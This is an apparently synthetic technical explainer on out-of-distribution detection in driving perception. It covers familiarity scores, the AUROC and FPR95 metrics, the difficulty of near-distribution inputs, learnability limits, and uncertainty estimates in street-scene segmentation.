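# Out-of-distribution detection in driving perception and its failure on near-distribution inputs

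## What a detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to do in a driving system

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of techniques for recognizing when an input to a machine-learning system in use does not resemble the system's training data. In automated driving, the inputs are mostly camera images and scans from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A neural network, the perception model, identifies objects, lanes and free space from these inputs, and planning software uses the results to steer and brake. The results can be badly wrong without any outward sign. An OOD detector is supposed to raise an alarm when the scene is unlike the training data, early enough for the car to slow down, hand over to a human or stop.

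### A model with no way to abstain

The lack of warning has a plain mechanical cause. A classifier computes a raw number z for each class in its training data and converts these numbers into shares with the softmax formula,

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

so the shares add up to 1 whatever the input. Take a model with three classes, pedestrian, car and cyclist, and put a kangaroo in front of the camera. If the raw numbers come out as 6, 1 and 0, the output is 99% pedestrian. That figure compares pedestrian with car and cyclist and with nothing else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the case of a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs: it may label an airplane with high confidence, if the airplane happens to share some feature that separates cats from dogs. A catch-all class for "other" does not really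 cure this, since it can learn only from examples that somebody thought to put in it.

The kangaroo example comes from a review by Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*. The review also lists a vehicle with a large bullbar and ordinary objects under new light or weather. Object detectors, the networks that draw boxes around objects, can also fail on such inputs by drawing no box at all.

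Training data are usually treated as a sample from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is very unlikely under it. This definition is hard to apply because, as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) points out, nobody can tell from a single photograph which distribution it came from. Researchers therefore follow a convention in which a dataset's held-out test images count as familiar, and images from another source or deliberately corrupted images count as OOD.

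Developers of driving systems already have an operational design domain (ODD), which describes in words the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system should work. But a network can fail on inputs that this description does not single out. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate this with traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car for the European market, so a check against the ODD would catch it. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images would pass the same check because it lies inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it.

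Training data can also fall outside the written list of conditions a model should handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images for runway detection with a written description of the landing approach, and found that only about 64% of the images fell within it. The list and the data are two different descriptions of where a model should work. An OOD detector is attractive because it relies on the data, so in principle it needs no list of hazards.

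### From score to fallback

An OOD detector is one kind of runtime monitor, a component that checks a model while it runs and can trigger a warning or a fallback. For each input x, the detector computes a single number s(x), the familiarity score, and compares it with a threshold τ. In the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the input counts as in-distribution if s(x) ≥ τ and as out-of-distribution if s(x) < τ, in which case the detector raises an alarm.

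A detector makes a car safer only if the driver or the system responds to its alarm. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the standard survey of the field, describes a car that warns the driver and hands over control. Hodge and colleagues add a fallback mode with reduced performance, which for a car could mean driving more slowly. A car without a driver can only slow down, pull over or stop. Regulators are now addressing this case. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment to the text replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Every fallback has drawbacks, since a driver needs time to take over and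 a car that stops in a live lane is an obstacle.

Developers have to set the detector's threshold τ before the car leaves the factory, when by assumption they have no sample of the unknown inputs. They usually set it using familiar data alone, for example so that 95% of held-out familiar inputs pass. The share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass depends heavily on what those inputs are. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports tests on image classifiers trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. One detector let through about 4% of the images from one unfamiliar dataset, 11% from another, and 51% from a third, which consists of photographed house numbers. A different detector, with its threshold set by the same rule, let through 14%, 5% and 5% of the same three datasets. Benchmark results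 often don't show this variation because they use a new threshold for each unfamiliar dataset, which a car cannot do.

### Where the score comes from

The score that takes the least computation comes from the perception model's own output. It is high when one class takes nearly all of the softmax share and low when the shares are spread evenly over several classes. This is a simple uncertainty estimate, a number meant to indicate how reliable a model's output is. The score can also come from the model's internal features, the long lists of numbers that its inner layers compute on the way to an answer. The detector then measures how far the features of a new image lie from those of the training images. A third option is to compute the score with a separate model or statistic that uses only the input, without the perception model.

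Li, Lu and colleagues object to scores from the output and from the features on principle. An evenly spread output shows that the known classes are hard to tell apart in this image, which also happens with perfectly familiar images, such as a blurred figure that could be a cyclist or a pedestrian. Features have a different weakness. A network keeps what helps it separate its training classes and may discard exactly the detail that would mark an input as new. On this argument the errors are built in, and better scoring formulas will not remove them. (They find separate generative models, which try to learn the distribution of the images directly, to have serious limitations of their own.)

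Dario and colleagues would reserve the name "OOD monitor" for components that examine only the input, because an alarm based on the network's outputs or features could mean either that the scene is unusual or that the network has mishandled a normal one. Most of the literature also uses the name for monitors that examine outputs or features. Hodge and colleagues note that a detector built into the model is efficient but depends on that model's performance, while a separate detector provides an independent check but adds another algorithm for the car to run.

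### What can be unfamiliar

An input can be new in its appearance or in its content. Under covariate shift, the images look different but the classes stay the same, for example in fog, at dusk, or with a new camera. The distribution of inputs changes, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while the relation of labels to inputs does not, P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x). Under semantic shift, classes appear that were absent from training, such as a sofa on the road. Benchmarks use a strict form of semantic shift, in which the training data and the shifted data have no labels in common. On real streets both shifts can occur together, as when a sofa lies on the road in fog.

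The distinction matters because the two kinds of shift call for different responses. For a new class, the model has no correct answer to give, so the only sensible response is to reject the input. When only the appearance changes, a correct answer exists, and engineers generally want the model to find it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat semantic shift as the mainstream target of OOD detection and describe detecting covariate shift as controversial, except in high-risk uses. Driving is surely a high-risk use, but a car that pulled over for every change of appearance, such as a wet road, would be useless.

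OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. Near-distribution inputs resemble it closely (an unlisted type of delivery vehicle, slight haze), while far-distribution inputs barely resemble it. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this distance. Some papers use the meaning of the classes, and others use the strength of an artificial disturbance or a measurement on the images, so an input that counts as "near" in one study may not in another. Hodge and colleagues list the gap in performance between far and near inputs among the field's open problems.

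### Two measures and a worked example

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so a lower value is better.

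A small calculation shows how the two relate. Suppose familiar scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of an OOD group have the same distribution shifted down by d. The threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs is −1.645. The share of the OOD group above that threshold is Φ(1.645 − d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The difference between one familiar and one OOD score has mean d and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(d/√2).

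| Shift d of the OOD group | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1% |

Almost no inputs from a group shifted by 4 pass as familiar. With the same detector and threshold, about three in four inputs from a group shifted by 1 do, because the two curves overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. At d = 2, more than a third of the unfamiliar inputs still pass as familiar, despite a high AUROC of 0.92. In every row, 5% of familiar inputs set off a false alarm, which would make false alarms frequent for a camera taking many frames a second.

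Papers that report FPR95 disagree on which class counts as "positive". The definition above takes familiar inputs as positive, as does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early and influential paper. Others take OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that refer to one another and switch between the two versions without explanation. The choice does not affect AUROC, and it does not affect FPR95 in the table because both curves have the same width. If the OOD group had a standard deviation of 2 and a shift of 4, however, FPR95 would be 12% with familiar inputs as positive and 24% with OOD inputs as positive.

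### Unfamiliar, wrong, harmful

Whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the model will err on it, and whether the error will hurt anyone are separate questions. OOD benchmarks test only how well a detector identifies unfamiliar inputs, and their users hope that unfamiliarity also indicates likely error and harm.

Guérin and colleagues show that unfamiliarity and error can be only loosely related. As they brightened the test images of a ten-class photo classifier step by step, its accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. The images are arguably OOD at the first step, yet a detector that rejected them all would mostly discard correct answers. Errors also occur on familiar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, notes that even the training set often contains images that the trained classifier gets wrong. Guérin and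 colleagues would therefore judge monitors by the errors they catch, whether or not the input is OOD.

What counts as an error depends on the task. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image with a class, such as road or pedestrian. Its usual accuracy measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), where higher is better. The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, and mIoU is the average over all classes.

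Dario and colleagues measured the mismatch in their runway experiment, though in aviation and with a deliberately simple detector. It checked four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are) and raised an alarm if any of them fell outside its usual range. On ordinary test images, the runway model erred about 20% of the time. The detector caught roughly a fifth of those errors, and nearly four in five of its alarms were for images that the model had handled correctly. In the heaviest artificial fog, the model erred on 29 images in a hundred and the detector caught 28 of those errors, but it also rejected 67 images that the model had handled correctly. With a medium blur like frosted glass, the model erred on 39 images in a hundred and the detector missed 33 of them. The blur evidently affected the model more than it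 changed the four properties. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate tolerable for rare disturbances, but they judge the overall loss of availability too great for deployment.

Hodge and colleagues complain that researchers tend to equate "in-distribution" with "safe", although a system can sometimes cope with unfamiliar inputs. They add that most studies examine how an error affects the perception model but not how it affects the vehicle. A mislabelled shopfront does not change how a car drives, but a missed pedestrian can. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so if a pedestrian is missing from the output for half a second, the car loses about 7 metres in which it could have been braking. A false alarm can also cause harm if the fallback is hard braking and a lorry is close behind.

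## Image classifiers: far inputs are caught more often than near ones

Researchers developed most familiarity scores on image classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole photograph. Their experiments don't involve driving, but they are easy to repeat, and the distinction between near and far inputs comes from them.

Research on image classifiers often uses three collections of very small photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, among them airplane, cat, horse and truck. CIFAR-100 has a hundred different ones, including flowers, fish, household devices and other vehicles. SVHN contains house numbers from street-view photographs. For a network that has learned the classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images are near inputs, because they also show single everyday objects, and house numbers are far inputs. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan,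 2021) credits the two terms to Winkens and colleagues (2020). Detectors at the time were much better at catching far inputs than near ones. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, several detectors picked out house numbers with an AUROC close to 0.99, while the best published figure for CIFAR-10 images was about 0.85.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection. Their images therefore look alike and differ only in class. The house numbers in the far test also differ in colour, edges and composition. A detector can flag them on appearance alone, so a high score on the far test is weak evidence that it can recognize a new class.

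### Three scores and what they measure

Most detectors build on one of three scores, each written below so that a higher value means a more familiar input. As before, z_k is the raw number the network computes for class k.

- Maximum softmax: s(x) = max_k [ exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ]
- Energy: s(x) = log Σ_j exp(z_j)
- Mahalanobis: s(x) = −min_k (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

The softmax score is the winning class's share, and it depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. The kangaroo with raw numbers 6, 1 and 0 has a softmax score of 0.99 and an energy of about 6. Subtracting 10 from each number leaves the softmax score at 0.99 but lowers the energy to about −4. The image now matches no class strongly, and "pedestrian" is only the least bad fit. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sharpness (how far one class stands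 out) from level (how strongly the image matches the known classes at all). Neither can generally be recovered from the other.

The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features f(x), usually those of the layer just before the output. The training images provide the average feature vector μ_k of each class and a single covariance matrix C that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the negative squared distance from f(x) to the nearest class average, after C has rescaled every direction by its usual spread. If two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second. The same deviation therefore lowers the score more in a feature that usually varies little than in one that varies a lot.

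### From CIFAR to ImageNet

Large pretrained models brought the first big improvement on near inputs. Fort and colleagues started with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, already trained to label photographs from ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 categories. After they trained a network further on CIFAR-100, its Mahalanobis score separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.96, up from 0.85. The same network's softmax score reached 0.92. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set instead, the Mahalanobis score reached about 0.985. The researchers also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 0.96, so the images are hard for people to separate too.

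This progress may not carry over to objects absent from pretraining. The pretraining collection has 21,000 categories and surely includes cats, trucks and airplanes, so the "unfamiliar" classes were new only to the last stage of training. Pretraining also does not fully explain the progress, since a smaller network of an older type scored only 0.82 with the same pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues developed OpenOOD v1.5 to standardize such comparisons. They ran about 40 methods on four familiar datasets, each with a near and a far group of test data. The largest familiar dataset, ImageNet-1K, has a thousand classes. The three basic scores had the following AUROC values.

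| Familiar dataset | Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet-1K | Softmax | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-1K | Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet-1K | Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 |

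In the table, the detectors generally caught far inputs more often than near ones, but on CIFAR-100, softmax and energy did slightly better on near inputs. The Mahalanobis score, which performed strongly on Fort and colleagues' transformers, was barely better than guessing on near inputs to an ordinary ImageNet network.

In the ImageNet rows, near test sets are harder partly by construction. ImageNet has a thousand diverse classes, so Zhang and colleagues could not use meaning to decide which test sets were near. They sorted the sets by how well detectors performed on them. Only the CIFAR rows, where they grouped the data by content, are independent evidence that near inputs are harder to detect.

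One method in this benchmark trains the network on sample outliers so that it learns to be unsure about them. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, it had the best near result, 0.88, but the sample outliers resembled one of the near test sets. On the far group it reached only 0.81, behind several methods that had seen no outliers. It helped mainly with inputs like its sample outliers, which in driving would mean hazards similar to those already collected.

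Zhang and colleagues also added corrupted, restyled and re-collected images of known classes to the familiar side of the ImageNet test. Most detectors' AUROC on near inputs fell by more than 0.10, and the softmax score's fell from 0.76 to 0.61. The detectors tended to flag altered images of known classes, such as a blurry dog, as new classes. Zhang and colleagues consider this a defect because a person would still recognize the dog. It may be less of a defect than they suggest. The classifier's accuracy was 76% on the ordinary images and 54% with the altered ones included, so it may have misclassified some of the images that the detectors flagged.

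### Where the scores stand in 2026

Detectors now catch far inputs well on ImageNet, but their detection of near inputs has improved little. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) refines the Mahalanobis score by adding a term for how much an image's distances to the thousand class averages vary. A familiar image tends to lie close to one average and far from the others. The paper reports these results, averaged over three networks. The last column is FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar.

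| Test set | Group | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 0.73 | 76% |
| NINCO | Near | 0.87 | 59% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 0.97 | 16% |
| Textures | Far | 0.93 | 36% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.93 | 37% |

A new detector beat the older ones it was compared with on both near sets but still let through most near images, despite an AUROC of 0.87 on NINCO.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, target near inputs. For each class, they find the 16 feature directions that the class activates most and check whether an image deviates from the class's usual pattern along them. Adding this signal to existing scores raised near AUROC for all 18 detectors they tried, on all seven networks. The gains were modest. With one of the strongest older detectors on a standard network, near AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.81, and far AUROC stayed at 0.96. Zhang and colleagues had already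 reached 0.82 on near inputs in 2023 by combining that detector with a network trained on more varied distortions.

No detector is yet reliably the best. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on vision-language models, which compare an image with class names, using seventeen different datasets as the familiar data. Every detector accepted more than 80% of the unfamiliar images on at least one dataset. Rankings also reversed between datasets. On a dataset of bird species, a score that measures sharpness let through 23% of unfamiliar images and one that measures level let through 2%, but on ImageNet the sharpness score did better. These results give a developer little assurance that the leading detector on a benchmark will also lead with a new camera in a new city.

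### Why near inputs are hard

The scores that catch far inputs rely on a mismatch between the image and the class that the network assigns to it. According to Shin and Kim, a far image largely fails to activate the features typical of that class. A near image activates them much as a real member of the class would. For example, a network that has learned to recognize pickup trucks by their wheels, cab and open bed will detect all of these on a vehicle that merely resembles a pickup truck.

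The resulting loss has an exact bound. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs and Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones. The total variation distance d between them is the largest possible difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

At a given threshold, a detector accepts a share a of the familiar inputs and a share b of the unfamiliar ones. The accepted inputs form a set, so a − b cannot exceed d. Since a cannot exceed 1 either,

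a ≤ min(1, b + d).

The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a against b as the threshold varies. The curve lies below the line b + d until that line reaches 1, at b = 1 − d, and below 1 from there on. Therefore

AUROC ≤ ∫₀^(1−d) (b + d) db + d = (1 − d²)/2 + d = 1/2 + d − d²/2.

(Tied scores do not break the bound. They count as one half, which amounts to joining points on the curve by straight lines, and these lines stay below the same limit.)

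For d = 0.2 the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. For example, a fifth of the familiar inputs might be unmistakably familiar, a fifth of the unfamiliar ones unmistakably new, and the rest of both groups might look the same. The best possible detector would then reach exactly 0.68. Because a − b ≤ d, a detector whose threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs must also accept at least 75% of unfamiliar ones, whatever its formula or network size.

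Two sets of images can be easy to tell apart and still overlap in a network's features, because a network may map very different images to nearly the same features. A score that uses only the features is subject to the same bound, with d now measured between the two distributions of features. Photographs of cats and dogs, for example, hardly overlap, since people can tell them apart. But when Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Nothing in the training had required the network to separate cats from dogs. A detector that keeps more of the image could in principle avoid this loss. With a slight change of weather, such as thin haze, however, the images themselves overlap, because the training data also contain some hazy days.

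### What familiar data alone can teach

The bound assumes that the detector's designer knows both distributions. In practice only the familiar one is available, which makes the problem harder. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a procedure can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Detection is learnable over that set if one procedure gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error in every situation as its training data grow.

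No single detector can be close to optimal in every situation, because familiar and new inputs can overlap. Suppose an image could equally well be familiar or new. The best decision is to accept it if new inputs are rare and to reject it if they are common, but the familiar training data contain no information about how common new inputs will be.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can still be unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, under mild conditions on a model family of limited capacity. Limited capacity normally guarantees that ordinary supervised learning works, but it does not guarantee that detection can be learned, roughly because unfamiliar inputs may lie in any of the gaps between familiar ones, and the training data do not show which gaps matter.

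Detection is learnable in some cases. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera technically meets that condition, but it can produce so many different images that the guarantee has little practical use. Fang and colleagues also reach a more useful conclusion, that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, which is the far case. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

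Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so the difficulty remains even when no threshold has to be chosen. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds a "no free lunch" theorem and shows that the problem is not always learnable even under a weaker definition of learnability. These results concern guarantees over broad families of situations, so a detector may still work well on the particular objects found in one city. But the theorems imply that anyone relying on the detector must first make some assumption about those objects or test it against them.

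### Distance is not the whole story

Several results show that detection does not always improve with distance from the training data. House numbers are the standard example of a far input, yet one of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' detectors missed them more often than any other images.

Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that generative models can rate images from a different dataset as more likely than images of the kind they were trained on. This is surprising because a model's estimate of how likely an image is seems like an ideal measure of familiarity. Li and colleagues, who cite that work among several with the same finding, argue that likelihood is the wrong quantity to use.

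Part of the explanation is geometric. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. In a bell-shaped distribution with that many dimensions and variance 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, but practically every sample lies about 55 units away from it. A point at the centre resembles none of the samples, yet a likelihood score would rank it as the most familiar input.

The other part is that a likelihood doesn't depend on where the unfamiliar inputs are. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model that has learned the familiar distribution perfectly gives lower scores to values farther from 0 in either direction, including many familiar values on the left. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the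 left, ranks lower values as more familiar and achieves a higher AUROC of 0.92, the best possible. Li and colleagues also found that, with real features from an ImageNet network, detection improved as they made their statistical model of the features less accurate.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports another exception to the pattern that far inputs are easier to detect, this time in medical and industrial images. Anthony, Liang and colleagues tested 40 methods on 7 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network had learned to classify skin lesions from photographs without pen marks, and the unfamiliar images had ink on the skin. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, even though black ink looks less like a lesion. Most of the methods likewise did worse when the foreign object differed in colour from the region the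 network had learned to examine. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit.

Anthony and colleagues recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs, leaving their texture unchanged, to rule out other differences between the red-ink and black-ink photographs. They trace the effect to the rescaling step in the Mahalanobis formula. Changes of colour move the features mostly along directions that already vary a lot in training, and the score gives less weight to those directions. Performance fell more for methods that rely on features than for those that rely on the output. The effect applies to small, hard-to-detect objects; colour charts that covered more of the picture were easy to detect in any colour. None of the benchmarks contains street scenes, so we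 can only guess whether detection would differ similarly between a grey object and an orange one on grey asphalt.

Some apparent failures on near inputs come from faults in the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, obtained an AUROC of 0.326 on a benchmark of scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The split treated memos as unfamiliar, but memos were in both the network's training data and the data that defined "familiar" for the detector. The detector therefore rated memos as familiar, and this was scored as an error. With memos removed and the network retrained, the AUROC was 0.911.

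This mistake does not seem to be widespread. Balachandran devised a check for it and ran it on 24 standard pairs of datasets. The check flagged only one pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that flag to the real difficulty of the pair. Another fault is better documented. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that some popular out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet consisted largely of images containing objects from ImageNet's own classes. They built the NINCO test set by hand to avoid this, and detection of near inputs is still poor on it.

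### Are the detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object in principle to output and feature scores because neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. They try to measure how much this matters with an oracle, a simple linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. If even the oracle cannot separate the two groups, they argue, the features lack the information needed to do so.

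On hard test sets, the oracle failed on some images. Even with the largest network tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, it fell more than 5% short of perfect separation between ImageNet and a set of new classes. Real detectors did worse than the oracle, mostly because they lacked information about which features to use. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best distinguished a given unfamiliar dataset, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average, but the best features for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

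Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label. As expected from the argument, output scores separated these photographs poorly from images of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

The usual remedies did not remove the problem. Extra training on outliers lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A catch-all "other" class mainly covered inputs similar to its examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognized bottles and cans as foreign but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues consider such a class unrealistic in fields such as autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

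Li and colleagues' diagnosis has independent support. Across 19 corrected test settings, Balachandran found that a classifier given labelled examples of both groups separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and that no detector without such examples matched it. Balachandran regards the two papers as complementary because Li and colleagues describe a limit of the task itself, whereas the faulty document benchmark was a fixable error.

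Li and colleagues call the oracle's errors "irreducible", which seems too strong. Their oracle is linear and uses only one layer's features. A more flexible one, or one with access to earlier layers, might find information that theirs missed. Shin and Kim's results also show that familiar data contain some useful signal that older scores ignored, though using it raised AUROC by only a few hundredths.

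A more practical reply is that a car may not need to answer the question Li and colleagues care about. If the network labels a dog as a cat and the car brakes for either, a missed alarm does no harm. Guérin and colleagues would judge alarms by the errors they catch, and some monitors are designed to detect errors directly. But this reply works only if the scores track errors better than they track novelty, and the case of the confident network and the dog gives some reason to doubt that they do. When a new object produces the same features as a known one, every score computed from those features will be the same for both, even when the difference matters for braking.

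## Uncertainty estimates in street-scene segmentation when the city or weather changes

A segmentation model already computes softmax probabilities for every pixel, and these could serve as a warning if more pixels become uncertain when the car leaves the conditions of the model's training data. Most tests of this idea start from Cityscapes, a collection of daytime street photographs from 50 European cities, mostly German and mostly in good weather. Annotators assigned the roughly two million pixels of each photograph to classes, of which researchers normally use 19, such as road, sidewalk, person and car.

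Researchers then test a model trained on these images on scenes from India, the United States or snowy weather. This is covariate shift, and many of the new scenes still look much like the training images. Uncertainty estimates are useful here if they rise at the pixels the model gets wrong.

### Dropout, ensembles and evidence

A single softmax output doesn't show how much the prediction depends on randomness in training. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles estimate this by comparing several predictions for the same image.

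Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues this random switching after training. The network processes the same image T times with different units off, which gives T sets of class probabilities for each pixel. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. Gal and Ghahramani proposed the method in 2016 as a low-compute approximation to averaging over all the network weights that fit the training data.

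A deep ensemble averages the outputs of M networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. This takes M times the computing and memory of one network. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) tested a "sub-ensemble" that needs less of both in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*. The sub-ensemble has one shared encoder that turns an image into features and ten decoders that each turn those features into labels.

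An evidential network needs only one pass. For each class c it outputs a number e_c ≥ 0, called the evidence for that class. Adding 1 gives α_c = e_c + 1, and the sum of these is S. The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class shares. With C classes, the predicted share and the total uncertainty are

p_c = α_c / S and u = C / S.

With three classes and no evidence, S is 3 and u is 1, the maximum. With evidence of 27 for road and none for the other two, S is 30, road gets 28/30 or 93%, and u falls to 0.1. The training procedure penalizes wrong predictions, a wide spread, and evidence for wrong classes, but only on training images, so nothing forces the evidence to be low on a street unlike those in the training images.

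Landgraf and colleagues compared these methods on a model built on SAM2, a large pretrained segmentation network. On familiar Cityscapes images, the sub-ensemble gave the best uncertainty estimates, but it was much slower and slightly less accurate than the plain model. The evidential network did worst on every measure.

### Doubt and disagreement

The usual summary of several predictions is predictive entropy, the entropy of their average p̄:

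H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c ln p̄_c.

It is 0 when one class has the whole share and highest when all classes have equal shares. It does not reveal whether each network was unsure or whether confident networks disagreed. Mutual information isolates the disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the M individual predictions:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m).

Suppose a two-member ensemble classifies a pixel as road or sidewalk. One member predicts probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit for entropy measured with natural logarithms). Each member's own entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 0.37 nats.

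| The two predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the last row, both members favour road, and the mutual information is 0. If the pixel is really sidewalk, both members are wrong, but the predictive entropy is as low as it would be if the pixel were road. The four numbers are the same whether the pixel is road or sidewalk, so no formula that uses only them can detect the mistake.

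For an evidential network, the average runs over the Dirichlet distribution, and the expected entropy has an exact formula, ψ(S + 1) − Σ_c (α_c/S) ψ(α_c + 1), where ψ is the digamma function. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, a 2026 conference paper, applies this decomposition to each pixel. With two classes, α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50) both predict (0.5, 0.5). The mutual information is 0.19 nats for the first, where the network has no evidence, and 0.005 nats for the second, where it has strong evidence for both classes.

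### Confidence under growing shift

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence are right. The standard measure is expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into groups B_s by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ_s (|B_s| / N) · |acc(B_s) − conf(B_s)|.

The simplest fix for a badly calibrated model is temperature scaling, which divides every raw number z_k by a constant T before the softmax step. With T = 2, the pedestrian probability for the kangaroo with raw numbers 6, 1 and 0 drops from 99% to 88%. The class with the highest probability never changes. Developers choose T using held-out familiar images.

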